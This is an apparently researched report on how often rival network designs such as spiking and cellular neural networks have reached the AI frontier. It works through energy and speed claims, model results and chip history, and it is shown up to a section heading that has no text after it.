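# How often rivals to mainstream deep learning have reached the frontier of AI, and what that means for safety research

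## What counts as a rival to mainstream deep learning, and what counts as reaching the frontier

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Almost all of the most capable AI systems today are neural networks that have many layers, learn through an algorithm called backpropagation, and run on graphics processors (GPUs). Mainstream deep learning means this family of networks. Most of its leading members now use the transformer, an architecture from 2017. Since the 1980s, researchers have also proposed quite different kinds of networks. Some copy the brain more closely, while others borrow from the physics of chaotic systems or the algebra of very long vectors. Their advocates have often expected them to match or overtake the mainstream.

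AI safety researchers have a practical interest in how often rivals to mainstream deep learning reach the frontier, because many of their methods depend on the internals of today's networks. A successor with different internals could make some of that work obsolete. Counting successes requires first knowing what the mainstream consists of, where a proposal departs from it, and what counts as success.

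### From weighted sums to transformers

The basic unit of a network, the neuron, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant offset *b*, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function φ:

$$y = \varphi(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

A common choice of φ returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Many neurons with the same inputs make up a layer, and a deep network feeds the outputs of one layer into the next. In matrix notation a layer is φ(*Wx* + *b*), where each row of *W* holds one neuron's weights. If φ were not nonlinear, a stack of layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't, because their matrices would multiply out to one matrix.

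Backpropagation calculates how much each weight in a network contributed to an error. For example, suppose two neurons in a row each multiply their input by a weight. If the input is 2 and the weights are 0.5 and 3, the first neuron outputs 1 and the second outputs 3. The right answer is 2, and the error is measured as half the squared difference. The calculation starts at the output, where the error rises at a rate of 1 as the output rises. The second weight multiplies a value of 1, so its slope is 1 × 1 = 1. The first weight acts through the second, so its slope is 1 × 3 × 2 = 6. Moving each weight against its slope by one hundredth of that slope changes the weights to 0.44 and 2.99, and the output drops from 3 to about 2.63. Training repeats this over enormous numbers of examples. One backward pass gives the slope for every weight in the network and takes about as much computation as a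 few forward passes, but it works only if each step in the chain has a usable slope.

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates backpropagation to 1963 and counts two reinventions since. Yet deep networks won wide acceptance only about three decades after most of their ingredients were in place, and Hooker attributes much of the delay to hardware. Ordinary processors (CPUs) handle complicated instructions well but work through them largely in sequence, fetching data over a narrow channel to memory. Neural networks mostly repeat one simple operation, matrix multiplication, a vast number of times. Each entry of a matrix product can be computed independently, so thousands of simple circuits can work in parallel. GPUs, which chip makers designed for graphics and video games, had such circuits. In Hooker's example, a 2012 Google project used 16,000 CPU cores to learn to classify cats, and a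 year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

The advantage is greatest for dense matrices, in which nearly every entry is nonzero and the numbers are arranged in regular blocks. Deleting scattered weights reduces the arithmetic in theory, but it breaks up the blocks, so the chips Hooker described in 2020 could not benefit from the reduction.

A transformer adds a way for the parts of a sequence to exchange information. A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. From each vector, learned matrices produce a query, a key and a value. Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025), in *The End of Transformers?*, a survey of alternatives, give the standard formula for the attention step. Written out for a single token *i*, whose new vector is *z*, it becomes:

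$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

*q*, *k* and *v* stand for queries, keys and values. The model multiplies the query of token *i* by the key of token *j*, entry by entry, and adds up the results to get one score for every pair of tokens. Dividing by the square root of the key length *d*ₖ keeps the scores from growing too large. The fraction on the right, known as the softmax function, turns each token's scores into positive shares that add up to one, and each token receives a blend of the tokens' values in those proportions. A small feed-forward network like the one described above then processes each token separately. The model repeats these two steps, often dozens of times, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The architecture's best-known weakness is that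 the number of pairwise scores quadruples when the text doubles in length.

### Where a proposal can differ

Some proposals change the neuron. A spiking neuron sends brief pulses over time instead of a single number, and a Kolmogorov–Arnold network replaces the fixed function φ with functions that the network learns. Others change the wiring, as in a cellular network, where each unit connects only to its neighbours on a grid. Reservoir computing changes the learning rule by training only the final layer of a large random network and leaving the rest fixed. State-space models and linear attention change how information is mixed across a sequence, carrying forward a running summary of fixed size, whereas a transformer compares all pairs of positions. Other researchers start from the hardware, building chips that keep memory and computation in the same place or draw power mainly when a signal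 arrives.

A change at one level can force changes at others. A spiking neuron either fires or does not, so its output has no usable slope, and anyone who adopts spiking neurons has to modify backpropagation or replace it. Spikes are also sparse and irregular, so much of the expected efficiency gain disappears on a GPU. A new sequence mixer requires far fewer changes. It can use the same neurons, training method and chips, and a laboratory can try it in a few layers of an existing design. Fichtl and colleagues survey only this level, so even a strong verdict from them would be weak evidence about brain-like neurons or new learning rules.

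Text diffusion models don't fit the scheme neatly. They fill in masked words across a whole passage over several rounds, whereas ordinary language models write from left to right. Raschka explains in *Beyond Standard LLMs* that one of them, LLaDA, uses the architecture of Meta's Llama 3 and differs mainly in its training objective and in letting every token attend to the tokens after it.

### What advocates claim, and what would confirm it

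Advocates have made three rather different claims for their networks, and evidence for one does not transfer to the others.

A claim of better accuracy needs a matched comparison, in which the rival and a well-tuned mainstream model get the same data, size, computation and tuning effort. Comparing the scores of finished products is not enough, because data and training can raise or lower a score a lot even when the architecture stays nearly the same. Google's Gemma 4 scored much higher on benchmarks than Gemma 3, yet Raschka points out in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* that the basic transformer block remains recognizable. Beating an older or carelessly tuned baseline is therefore weak evidence for a rival.

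Claims that a rival needs less time, money or energy are easy to get wrong, because a formula for how computation grows leaves out constant factors. According to a survey by Fichtl and colleagues, the time to train a standard transformer grows with *n*²*d* + *nd*², where *n* is the number of tokens and *d* the width of the network, and linear attention reduces this to *nd*². The possible saving is the ratio of the two, *n*/*d* + 1. For a network 4,096 numbers wide, that is about 1.24 at 1,000 tokens and about 245 at a million. The same survey reports that FlashAttention, a method that uses GPU memory more efficiently, made ordinary attention two to four times faster without changing the formula. The evidence that counts is therefore measured time, money or energy on real hardware, at equal accuracy and at lengths people use, compared with the best current implementation of the mainstream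 model. Energy measurements should cover the whole system, including memory traffic, and not only the arithmetic.

The third claim is that a rival has a better theoretical foundation, such as closer agreement with biology or a theorem about which functions a network can represent. Such a theorem can be correct without showing that training ever finds those functions. To confirm the claim, the theory would have to correctly predict something about networks people train that existing accounts of deep learning do not already predict. Even then, the rival's networks might perform no better, so the claim can be right while the rival remains far from the frontier.

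Hooker's essay raises an objection that applies to all of this. An idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better, which she calls a hardware lottery. Comparing systems on GPUs therefore favors mainstream deep learning. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about chips specialized for transformers, which could lead the field to neglect text diffusion even if it were better in the long run. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other machines. Still, safety researchers need to know which systems people will build, and a good idea that runs badly on every available chip is no more likely to be built soon than a bad one. The objection matters more for long-term forecasts, because the available chips will change.

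### The frontier and the five outcomes

The frontier consists of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given date. How far a model is from it depends on the measure used. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that on October 23, 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored that model, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, at 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days, using the same firm's Progress Index, which keeps one scale over time. It estimates that Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3, when it scored 337 against 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2.

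A reasonable convention is to say that a rival has reached the frontier if a general-purpose model that relies on it matches a score that the best public model first reached no more than six months earlier. A stricter test would leave almost nothing to examine, because the top models are closed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Before general-purpose models existed, the nearest equivalent to reaching the frontier was achieving the leading result on a broad benchmark of the day, such as the ImageNet test of image recognition.

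What became of each proposal then falls into one of five classes. Where more than one test fits, the higher row applies.

| Outcome | Test |
|---|---|
| Replaced the mainstream | At some date, most frontier models used the proposal in place of what came before. |
| Absorbed as a component | At least one frontier model uses it for part of its work, inside an otherwise mainstream network. |
| Niche use | No frontier model uses it, but people other than its inventors rely on it for some practical task. |
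| No lasting use | Five years or more after the proposal, it has neither kind of user. |
| Too early to score | It is less than five years old and has neither kind of user yet. |

The top two rows are the hardest to tell apart. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists 69 of Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93 layers as a form of linear attention and the other 24 as sparse attention, which compares each token with a selection of the other tokens. The model could be called a transformer with new parts or a new architecture that keeps parts of the transformer. Raschka puts some earlier mixed models in each category and accepts that a single category would be defensible. Under the tests above, one such model is enough to count linear attention as absorbed, but replacement would require a majority of frontier models.

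The five-year limit is also arbitrary, and applying it to mainstream deep learning would have given the wrong result. Researchers first combined backpropagation with deep convolutional networks, a design for images, in 1989. Someone scoring this work in 1994 would have classed it as a niche tool at best. A class therefore shows where a proposal stands in December 2026, and an idea in the bottom half of the table can still move up.

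### What outsiders can see

Outsiders cannot apply these tests directly to the leading closed laboratories' models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes that model as a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer, which sends each token through only some of its weights. The company credits part of the gain over earlier Gemini models to architectural developments that the description does not specify.

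This reticence is common. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers on a hundred questions about disclosure, including whether they describe the model's architecture in detail. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New questions and new companies may explain some of the drop, but Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14. Raschka (2026), in *My Workflow for Understanding LLM Architectures*, finds that papers from open-weight developers are also less detailed than they used to be. Published weights make up for much of this, because anyone who can run a model can also see what its layers do.

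The evidence therefore comes from leading open-weight models a few months behind the frontier, from published research models, and from whatever closed laboratories choose to disclose. It is likely to miss some components that mainstream models have absorbed from rivals, since a laboratory can swap a few layers without telling anyone. A wholesale replacement would be harder to hide, because it would probably require different training software, possibly different chips, and staff who never talked about it. That argument is weaker for a new sequence mixer, which needs none of these things.

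### Which proposals belong in the count

This report counts a proposal as a rival paradigm if its advocates have presented it as able to match or replace mainstream deep learning on general tasks, and if researchers other than its inventors have built a body of research on it. Researchers constantly publish new network designs, and almost all of them disappear, so a success rate based on every design would be near zero and a poor guide to how serious contenders fare.

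Requiring a rival to have a literature should raise the success rate, because it favours ideas that had already shown some promise. Requiring an ambitious claim tends to lower the rate, because it excludes modest improvements that laboratories adopted without anyone calling them revolutionary. Any base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which something happened, depends on such choices.

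Each proposal has to be compared with the mainstream of its own day, including proposals that later became mainstream themselves. Deep convolutional networks were once outsiders, and the transformer displaced an earlier standard for language. Hooker recalls that until the mid-1980s most AI research pursued symbolic methods, which used hand-built stores of knowledge and rules for reasoning over them, and neural networks of any kind were the rival. If "mainstream" meant only what won, no rival could ever have replaced it.

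## Spiking neural networks

A spiking neural network replaces the ordinary artificial neuron with one that adds up its inputs over time and sends out a brief pulse, called a spike, whenever the total is high enough. Nerve cells signal in roughly this way. The brain's roughly 100 billion neurons run on about 20 watts, and advocates of spiking networks hope that imitating the way neurons signal will bring some of that efficiency to AI.

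### The neuron and its codes

Most work in the field uses the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its running total, the membrane potential, behaves like the charge on a capacitor that slowly leaks. Fono, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable AI*, start from that electrical circuit and derive a version that advances in discrete time steps, which is easier to run on a computer:

$$\tilde{u}_t = \beta\,u_{t-1} + \sum_j w_j\,s_{j,t}, \qquad s_t = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \tilde{u}_t \ge \vartheta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}, \qquad u_t = \tilde{u}_t - \vartheta\,s_t$$

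Here *s*ⱼ,ₜ is 1 if input neuron *j* spikes at step *t* and 0 otherwise, and *w*ⱼ is the weight on that input. The decay β sets how much of the old potential remains after each step. If the new potential reaches the threshold ϑ, the neuron spikes and its potential drops by ϑ.

Suppose a neuron starts at a potential of zero, with a decay of 0.5, a threshold of 1, and a total input of 0.6 at every step. After step one, the potential is 0.6. At step two, half of that remains and the new input raises it to 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9. At step three, it reaches 0.45 + 0.6 = 1.05, so the neuron fires its first spike and keeps the remaining 0.05. The next spike comes at step six. An input of 0.5 would never produce a spike, because the leak would keep the potential just below 1.

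Every spike looks the same, so a network needs a code to represent the size of a value. In rate coding, the number of spikes within a fixed window of time steps represents the value. A window of five steps allows zero to five spikes, and therefore six different values. In time-to-first-spike coding, only the timing matters, and a larger value produces an earlier spike. Five steps again give six values (five possible moments, or no spike), but each value takes at most one spike. *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (Zhao, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) also represents negative numbers this way, using a reference moment in the middle of the window. A spike before that moment means a positive value, and a spike after it means a negative one.

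### Training a neuron that jumps

A spiking neuron outputs 0 when its potential is below a threshold and 1 otherwise. The slope of this function is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is infinite, so backpropagation passes back no error signal and the network learns nothing.

Surrogate gradients get around this by replacing the step's slope with an invented one on the backward pass, while the forward pass still uses real spikes. *SATA* (Yin, Moitra and colleagues, 2022) uses a simple version, in which the slope is 1/*c* if the potential lies within *c*/2 of the threshold and zero otherwise. With *c* = 0.5 and a threshold of 1, a neuron at 0.9 gets a slope of 2 and a neuron at 0.6 gets a slope of zero. Training therefore adjusts weights that nearly caused a spike or only just caused one.

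The method works, but it takes a lot of computation and memory. Each potential depends on the one before it, so the backward pass has to run through every time step as well as every layer, and the computer has to store all the potentials and spikes. Yin and colleagues simulated a training chip that skipped the calculations silent neurons made unnecessary, including about 94% of the multiplications in the forward pass. Training a spiking network on it still took 1.27 times as much energy as training an ordinary network on a comparable design.

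Conversion avoids the problem. Engineers train an ordinary network and then translate its outputs into spikes. The translation is straightforward if the neurons do not leak, because each neuron then just adds up its input. An input of 0.6 per step over four steps adds up to 2.4, so a neuron with a threshold of 1 fires twice. In general, the number of spikes is the total input divided by the threshold, rounded down. Rounding values to a few levels like this is called quantisation, and developers routinely use it to make ordinary deep learning models smaller and cheaper to run. A converted spiking network is therefore very nearly a quantised network that represents its numbers as spikes, which matters a great deal for the energy argument.

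### "Third generation" and cheap additions

In 1997 Wolfgang Maass called spiking networks the "third generation" of neural networks, after perceptrons, which output 0 or 1, and smoother sigmoidal neurons. According to Fono and colleagues, the label came with a mathematical analysis of what spiking neurons can compute, which makes it a claim about theoretical foundations. Nearly thirty years later, the networks that replaced sigmoidal ones still do not use spikes. Fono and colleagues point out that a spike carries less information than the real number an ordinary neuron sends, though the neuron's memory and the timing of its spikes may make up for it. They leave open whether spikes alone can deliver the brain's advantages or whether engineers would have to copy more of its biology.

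The energy argument has held up better. An ordinary neuron multiplies every input by a weight. Because a spike is either present or absent, a spiking neuron only has to add the weight when one arrives, and it can stay idle the rest of the time. Chips use far less energy to add than to multiply. In *SpikingBrain*, a report on two spiking language models, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) put the energy for multiplying and adding two 16-bit numbers at 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), the 8-bit version at 0.23, and an 8-bit addition alone at 0.03. Their smaller model sends an average of 1.13 spikes per value, which would take 0.034 picojoules, 85% less than 8-bit arithmetic and almost 98% less than 16-bit.

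### Where the energy claim breaks even

Counting arithmetic alone, the break-even point takes two lines to derive. Suppose a neuron has *N* inputs and the window lasts *T* steps. If each input spikes with probability *s* at each step, the spiking neuron performs *NTs* additions. An ordinary neuron needs one multiplication with addition for every input that is not zero, or *Nd* in total, where *d* is the nonzero share. If such an operation costs *k* times as much as an addition, the spiking neuron uses less energy when

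$$T\,s < k\,d, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad s < \frac{k\,d}{T}$$

With the 8-bit figures above, *k* is 0.23/0.03, or about 7.7. If a spiking network runs for five time steps and a fifth of the ordinary network's inputs are nonzero, the spiking network uses less energy as long as its firing rate stays below 31%. Many spiking networks for images fire at a third of that rate or less, so by this accounting they use much less energy.

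The accounting compares the spiking network with an ordinary one of much higher precision, and it ignores the energy needed to move data. Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, corrected both flaws. They paired each rate-coded network with a quantised "twin" that has the same layout, the same weight precision and just enough bits to express the same values. A window of *T* steps can express *T* + 1 values, so the twin needs log₂(*T* + 1) bits, rounded up, which is three bits for five steps. The twins were about as accurate as the spiking networks. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images, a network called VGG16 scored 71.4% with spikes over five steps and 71.5% as a three-bit twin.

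Moving data takes more energy than arithmetic. The comparison assumes a neuromorphic chip, which spreads neurons over many small cores, each with its own memory, and sends each spike between cores as a separate message. Each message carries routing information, and Yan and colleagues estimate that it takes 3 picojoules to send, based on published figures for Intel's Loihi chip. Data sent in bulk takes 0.25 picojoules per bit, so sending the twin's three bits takes 0.75 picojoules per input. The two networks therefore use the same energy to move data when a neuron spikes an average of 0.25 times over five steps, a firing rate of 5%. The break-even rate is 5.7% in the full model, which also includes arithmetic, reading weights, and reading and writing every neuron's potential at every step.

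Yan and colleagues raised and lowered each energy estimate by 50%. Changing the energy used by additions or multiplications moved the break-even point by at most 0.05 percentage points, while changing the energy used to move data shifted it to between 3.4% and 10.8%. Replacing multiplications with additions, the basis of the popular argument for spiking networks, is therefore close to irrelevant to the energy comparison.

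To see where real networks fall, they measured firing rates on image and language tasks and entered them into the model. The last column shows the spiking network's energy use divided by its twin's, so a figure above 1 means the spiking network uses more energy.

| Network and task | Time steps | Firing rate | Energy relative to twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 (small images) | 3 | 5.5% | 0.99 |
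| VGG16, CIFAR-10 (small images) | 7 | 8.2% | 2.24 |
| RepVGG, ImageNet (large images) | 10 | 12.4% | 2.23 |
| Transformer, SST-2 (sentiment of sentences) | 3 | 34.0% | 1.50 |
| Transformer, SST-2 (sentiment of sentences) | 15 | 30.4% | 3.76 |

Spiking transformers do badly because about a third of their inputs fire at each step. At that rate, sending every time slot in bulk, whether or not it contains a spike, is more efficient than sending a separate message for each spike. The spiking network sends *T* bits where its non-spiking twin sends log₂(*T* + 1). For fifteen steps that is 15 bits against 4, a ratio of 3.75, and a spiking version of Meta's Llama-2 7B came out at 3.79. More precision makes the ratio worse, because the number of time steps grows in proportion to the number of possible values, while the twin's bits grow only with the logarithm of that number.

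These ratios are calculated from a model that leaves out the control circuits that detect and schedule spikes, which probably favors the spiking networks slightly. The model also assumes neurons that don't leak. Adding a leak to the image networks at five time steps lowered their firing rates and narrowed the gap, but their non-spiking twins still used less energy. Hooker's hardware lottery is a weak objection here, because both networks in the comparison run on the kind of chip that spiking researchers designed for themselves.

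### Spiking language models

A group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has tried to make spiking language models of useful size by converting an existing model. SpikingBrain-7B, from September 2025, began as Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight transformer from Alibaba. The group replaced the attention in half of the model's layers with linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary of the text, and limited attention in the other half to about the last 4,000 tokens. It then trained the altered model on 150 billion more tokens, under 2% of what training from scratch typically takes.

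On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, SpikingBrain-7B scored 65.8, against 74.2 for the model it came from. This test used floating point, with no spikes, so the loss comes from the new attention layers. In a separate evaluation, switching on spike coding together with 8-bit weights lowered the MMLU score from 67.5 to 65.5. The larger SpikingBrain-76B activates 12 billion weights per token but still scored 73.6, slightly below the 75.3 of the 7-billion-weight model it came from.

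The speed figures attracted more attention. With an input of a million tokens on 32 GPUs, SpikingBrain-7B produced its first output token after 1.05 seconds and Qwen2.5 after 27.9, a 26.5-fold speed-up. The advertised 100-fold speed-up is for 4 million tokens. The group could not run Qwen2.5 at that length, so it extrapolated the time from a fitted curve. Neither speed-up comes from the spikes. Pan and colleagues tested a smaller model, changing one ingredient at a time. With a 128,000-token input, the new attention mechanism cut the wait for the first token from 12.6 seconds to 4.7. For spike coding alone they list the same 12.6 seconds, because on a GPU the spikes run as ordinary integers.

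The neurons in this design have no leak, and on a GPU a single operation replaces the whole time window by dividing a value by the threshold and rounding the result. A spiking chip would send the rounded number as binary digits, one per time step, so that a 5 (binary 101) becomes a spike, a pause and a spike. This avoids the long windows of rate coding, but it is hard to distinguish from bit-serial arithmetic, in which an ordinary digital chip processes a quantised number one bit at a time and skips the zeros. Any remaining advantage would have to come from hardware that sits idle until a spike arrives.

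Pan and colleagues concede that their 85% and 98% savings assume ideal hardware of that kind. Memory chips deliver weights in blocks, so a silent channel saves nothing if its neighbour in the same block is active. For the successor model, *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (April 2026) designed a matrix-multiplication unit for spikes and simulated it at the level of individual logic gates. It drew 46% to 48% less power than an 8-bit design for the same job and took up 71% less area. That power saving would be worthwhile, but it is roughly half the 85% calculated earlier. The unit also reads its weights and inputs from outside, so the comparison leaves out some of the energy used to move data, and nobody has yet made the chip.

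SpikingBrain2.0 has 5 billion weights and was adapted from Qwen3-4B. It scored 69.0 on MMLU against 73.1 for Qwen3-4B, after only 14 billion tokens of further training. With 4 million tokens of input, it produced its first token in 46 seconds against 471, again because of its attention layers. But on RULER, a test of retrieving information from documents, it scored 50.9 at 32,000 tokens against 62.3 for Qwen3-4B, although long texts are supposed to be its strength. The group notes that neuromorphic hardware is "not yet widely available", and it built a second version for GPUs that uses 8-bit floating-point numbers and no spikes.

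In September 2026, Zhao and colleagues instead trained a spiking model from scratch. It copies GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at its full size of 1.5 billion weights, and each neuron spikes at most once per window. The time of that spike changes smoothly with the inputs, which gives training a usable gradient for much of the network. On a collection of Wikipedia text, the model reached a perplexity of 26.6, against 20.4 for the original. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, roughly as the number of equally likely options, so lower is better. The gap was wider on LAMBADA, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage and usually needs the whole passage to do it. The spiking model got 39.4% right and GPT-2 got 51.2%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that small rounding errors in the spike times accumulate over a long context.

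The two models scored similarly on common-sense questions, averaging 49.5% and 51.6%. But the baseline appears to be OpenAI's original model, which was trained on different data, so newer data may have helped the spiking model.

Nothing in that study ran on a neuromorphic chip. Its energy estimate is a count of spikes in a sister model based on BERT, an older transformer for classifying text. The count came to 0.80 spikes per neuron, against 1.2 and 3.2 for two rate-coded rivals. Since each neuron spikes at most once, this means that most neurons do spike. Under the energy figures in Yan and colleagues' model, sending 0.80 spikes takes 2.4 picojoules, while an ordinary 8-bit value sent in bulk takes 2.0. Zhao and colleagues say that their count leaves out memory traffic and can't establish an advantage over ordinary networks.

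### Chips, outcome and the case that remains

Neuromorphic chips are still mostly used for research. IBM's TrueNorth, with a million spiking neurons, dates from 2014, and Intel's Loihi followed a few years later. In 2024 Intel delivered Hala Point, a system of more than a billion artificial neurons, to Sandia National Laboratories for research. Commercial products are small and designed for sensors that have to stay on with very little power. SynSense, for example, has sold a chip that combines a spiking processor with a camera that reports only the pixels that change. The camera produces hardly any data when the scene is quiet, and this sparse stream of events suits spiking networks.

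Spiking neural networks belong in the niche-use class. Neuroscientists use them to model the brain, and a few engineers use them for low-power sensing, but no known frontier model contains them. A laboratory is also unlikely to have secretly adopted them, because it would need many new chips to benefit from the spikes. The most capable spiking language models are conversions of small open-weight transformers and score below the originals.

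Advocates can still make a respectable case for spiking networks, but it depends on hardware. Yan and colleagues' model assumes that sending a spike takes 3 picojoules, twelve times as much energy as sending a bit of bulk data. At that ratio, rate-coded spiking networks used less energy than their non-spiking counterparts in only one of twelve tests with VGG16. At a ratio of four they used less in eleven, and when a spike took the same energy as a bulk bit they used 13% to 41% less in all twelve. The 3-picojoule figure comes from the first generation of Loihi, and chip designers have since proposed several accelerators that use less energy to send sparse messages.

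Better codes also help. With at most one spike per value, the same image networks used less energy than their counterparts in seven of the twelve tests, even at today's energy per spike, and a third less in the best test. The requirement is stricter for language models. If 0.80 spikes per value is typical, a spike would have to use less energy than ten bulk bits to beat an 8-bit network on communication, and less than five to beat a 4-bit one. That seems within reach of a good chip, but the network would also have to keep its accuracy with one spike per neuron, and the GPT-2 experiment suggests that it currently does not.

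The brain is the oldest evidence that advocates of spiking networks cite, and it shows that a system built on spikes can be intelligent while running on 20 watts. But the brain also keeps memory next to computation, leaves most of its neurons silent at any moment and has wiring that nobody has managed to copy, so its low power use is weak evidence of how much of the energy saving is due to the spikes.

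## Cellular and chaotic neural networks

Spiking networks change the neuron but usually keep the layers of mainstream deep learning. Cellular neural networks replace the layers with a grid of simple units, called cells, typically one for each pixel of an image. Each cell connects only to its neighbours. Chaotic neural networks, which date from about the same time, use units whose activity follows fixed rules but is practically unpredictable. Both families treat computing as a physical process in which the network evolves from a starting state, and the state it settles in is the answer.

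### How a cellular network computes

Chua and Yang (1988), in *Cellular Neural Networks*, proposed building each cell as a small analogue circuit around a capacitor, whose voltage *x* is the cell's state. In suitable units, the cell in row *i* and column *j* obeys

$$\frac{dx_{ij}}{dt} = -x_{ij} + \sum_{k,l} A_{kl}\,y_{i+k,\,j+l} + \sum_{k,l} B_{kl}\,u_{i+k,\,j+l} + z, \qquad y_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|x_{ij}+1| - |x_{ij}-1|\right)$$

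The sums run over the cell and its eight neighbours, so *k* and *l* take the values −1, 0 and 1. The input *u* is usually the brightness of a pixel, *y* is the cell's output, and *z* is a constant. The output equals the state when the state is between −1 (white) and 1 (black), and stays at the nearer limit outside that range. On its own, the voltage would decay to zero. The table *A* sets how strongly each output in the neighbourhood feeds back into the cell, and *B* does the same for the inputs. Every cell uses the same two tables, which Chua and Yang called cloning templates. With nine entries in each table plus *z*, 19 numbers determine the behaviour of a network of any size.

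One of the templates Chua and Yang simulated has a 2 in the centre of *A*, a 1 for each of the four direct neighbours, and zeros everywhere else, including *B* and *z*. If the starting image is a 3 × 3 black square with a white speck in the middle, the middle cell's voltage starts at −1 and initially rises at a rate of 1 − 2 + 4 = 3. It crosses zero after 0.29 units of time, reaches 1 after 0.51 and settles at 2 + 4 = 6, which gives an output of 1, so the speck turns black. The surrounding cells stay black because their own feedback and their black neighbours outweigh the one white cell. With the component values Chua and Yang chose, a unit of time is a microsecond.

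The same template also erases useful detail such as thin lines. A black pixel at the end of a thin line has one black neighbour and three white ones, so its rate of change is −1 + 2 + 1 − 3 = −1 and it turns white. The next pixel then becomes the end of the line and turns white too. In a companion paper, *Cellular Neural Networks: Applications* (1988), Chua and Yang found a similar fault in an averaging template, which removed noise from Chinese characters but damaged their corners. When they increased each cell's feedback from itself, the network recovered the original character exactly under mild noise.

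Edge detection took three attempts. The first template traced the outline of a diamond but kept only the corners of a square. The second traced the square but added four stray dots. The third also used *B*, which kept the original image acting on the cells as they changed, and it worked on both shapes. Lowering *z* from −1.5 to −3 then turned the edge detector into a corner detector.

Chua and Yang also proved that if any two cells affect each other equally, a cellular neural network always settles, so it cannot oscillate or become chaotic. They defined a quantity resembling energy and showed that it never rises and has a lower limit. If the feedback from a cell to itself is greater than 1, every output ends at exactly −1 or 1.

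### From the Universal Machine to a camera for factories

Cellular neural networks were attractive because they were fast. All cells work at once, so an operation on nearby pixels takes no longer on a 512 × 512 image than on a 16 × 16 one. Operations that depend on distant pixels take longer on larger images, because information travels from neighbour to neighbour. Chua and Yang's 1988 results all came from circuit simulations, but *CNN Technology* (Zarándy, Horváth and Szolgay, 2018), a retrospective by researchers in the field, puts the speed advantage over digital computers at two to three orders of magnitude.

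A circuit with one fixed template can do only one job. In 1993 Tamás Roska and Chua designed the Universal Machine, which gave each cell a small memory and some logic, and added a central unit to send all the cells one template after another. This made the network a programmable analogue computer. More than fifteen laboratories started chip projects, and Zarándy and colleagues count almost ten thousand papers on cellular neural networks by 2018.

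The best-known chips came from Seville. According to Rodríguez-Vázquez, Fernández-Berni and colleagues (2018), in *CMOS Vision Sensors*, the ACE16k could multiply every 3 × 3 neighbourhood of an image by a template and add up the results in under 1.5 microseconds. With 128 × 128 cells, that is about 100 billion multiplications a second, far more than a desktop processor of 2004 could manage. Its peak figures, 330 billion operations a second and 82.5 billion per watt, imply a power draw of 4 watts. However, Ercsey-Ravasz, Roska and Néda (2008), in *Cellular neural networks for NP-hard optimization problems*, reported that saving one image from the chip took roughly 10 milliseconds, enough time for more than 6,000 template operations, so it was fast only if a program did a lot of work on each image before reading anything out.

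The Seville group founded a company, AnaFocus, whose Eye-RIS system suited that limitation well. Each of its 176 × 144 cells contained light sensors, so images arrived in all the cells at once, and a processor on the same chip turned the extracted features into a decision. In one application it checked parts on a conveyor belt and sent out only whether each part was defective. Rodríguez-Vázquez and colleagues report a speed of about 1,000 images a second at 60 billionths of a watt per pixel, or 1.5 milliwatts for the whole array. The low power use is a real advantage, but they concede that such sensors lag behind ordinary image sensors in industry and lack standards, and that circuitry inside each pixel makes the pixel larger.

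Larger pixels mean that fewer fit on a chip. In *On the Quantization of Cellular Neural Networks for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Xu (2019) reported that recent analogue chips were limited to 256 × 256 pixels and that circuit noise restricted them to 7 bits of precision or less, too little for an ordinary 8-bit grey image.

The British imaging firm e2v bought AnaFocus in 2014 for up to €34.2 million, when AnaFocus expected annual sales of about €11 million (IMV Europe, *E2v acquires CMOS company AnaFocus for €34.2m*, 2014). e2v wanted both its vision chips and its skill in designing custom sensors. In September 2026, Teledyne e2v (2026) announced two new products from Seville, both conventional sensors that deliver images for other hardware to process. One captures about a million pixels 3,000 times a second, more than 100 times as many pixels per second as Eye-RIS handled. Conventional sensors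 are now so fast, and digital processors so cheap, that computing inside the pixel is worthwhile only when very little power is available.

The University of Manchester continues to work on chips that compute in each of their programmable pixels. In one experiment, the sensor sent out 30 specially exposed images a second, and a network used them to reconstruct video at 480 frames a second. The researchers trained the exposure pattern in the pixels together with the reconstruction network, so even here they did not design the operations by hand.

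### Why learned convolution won

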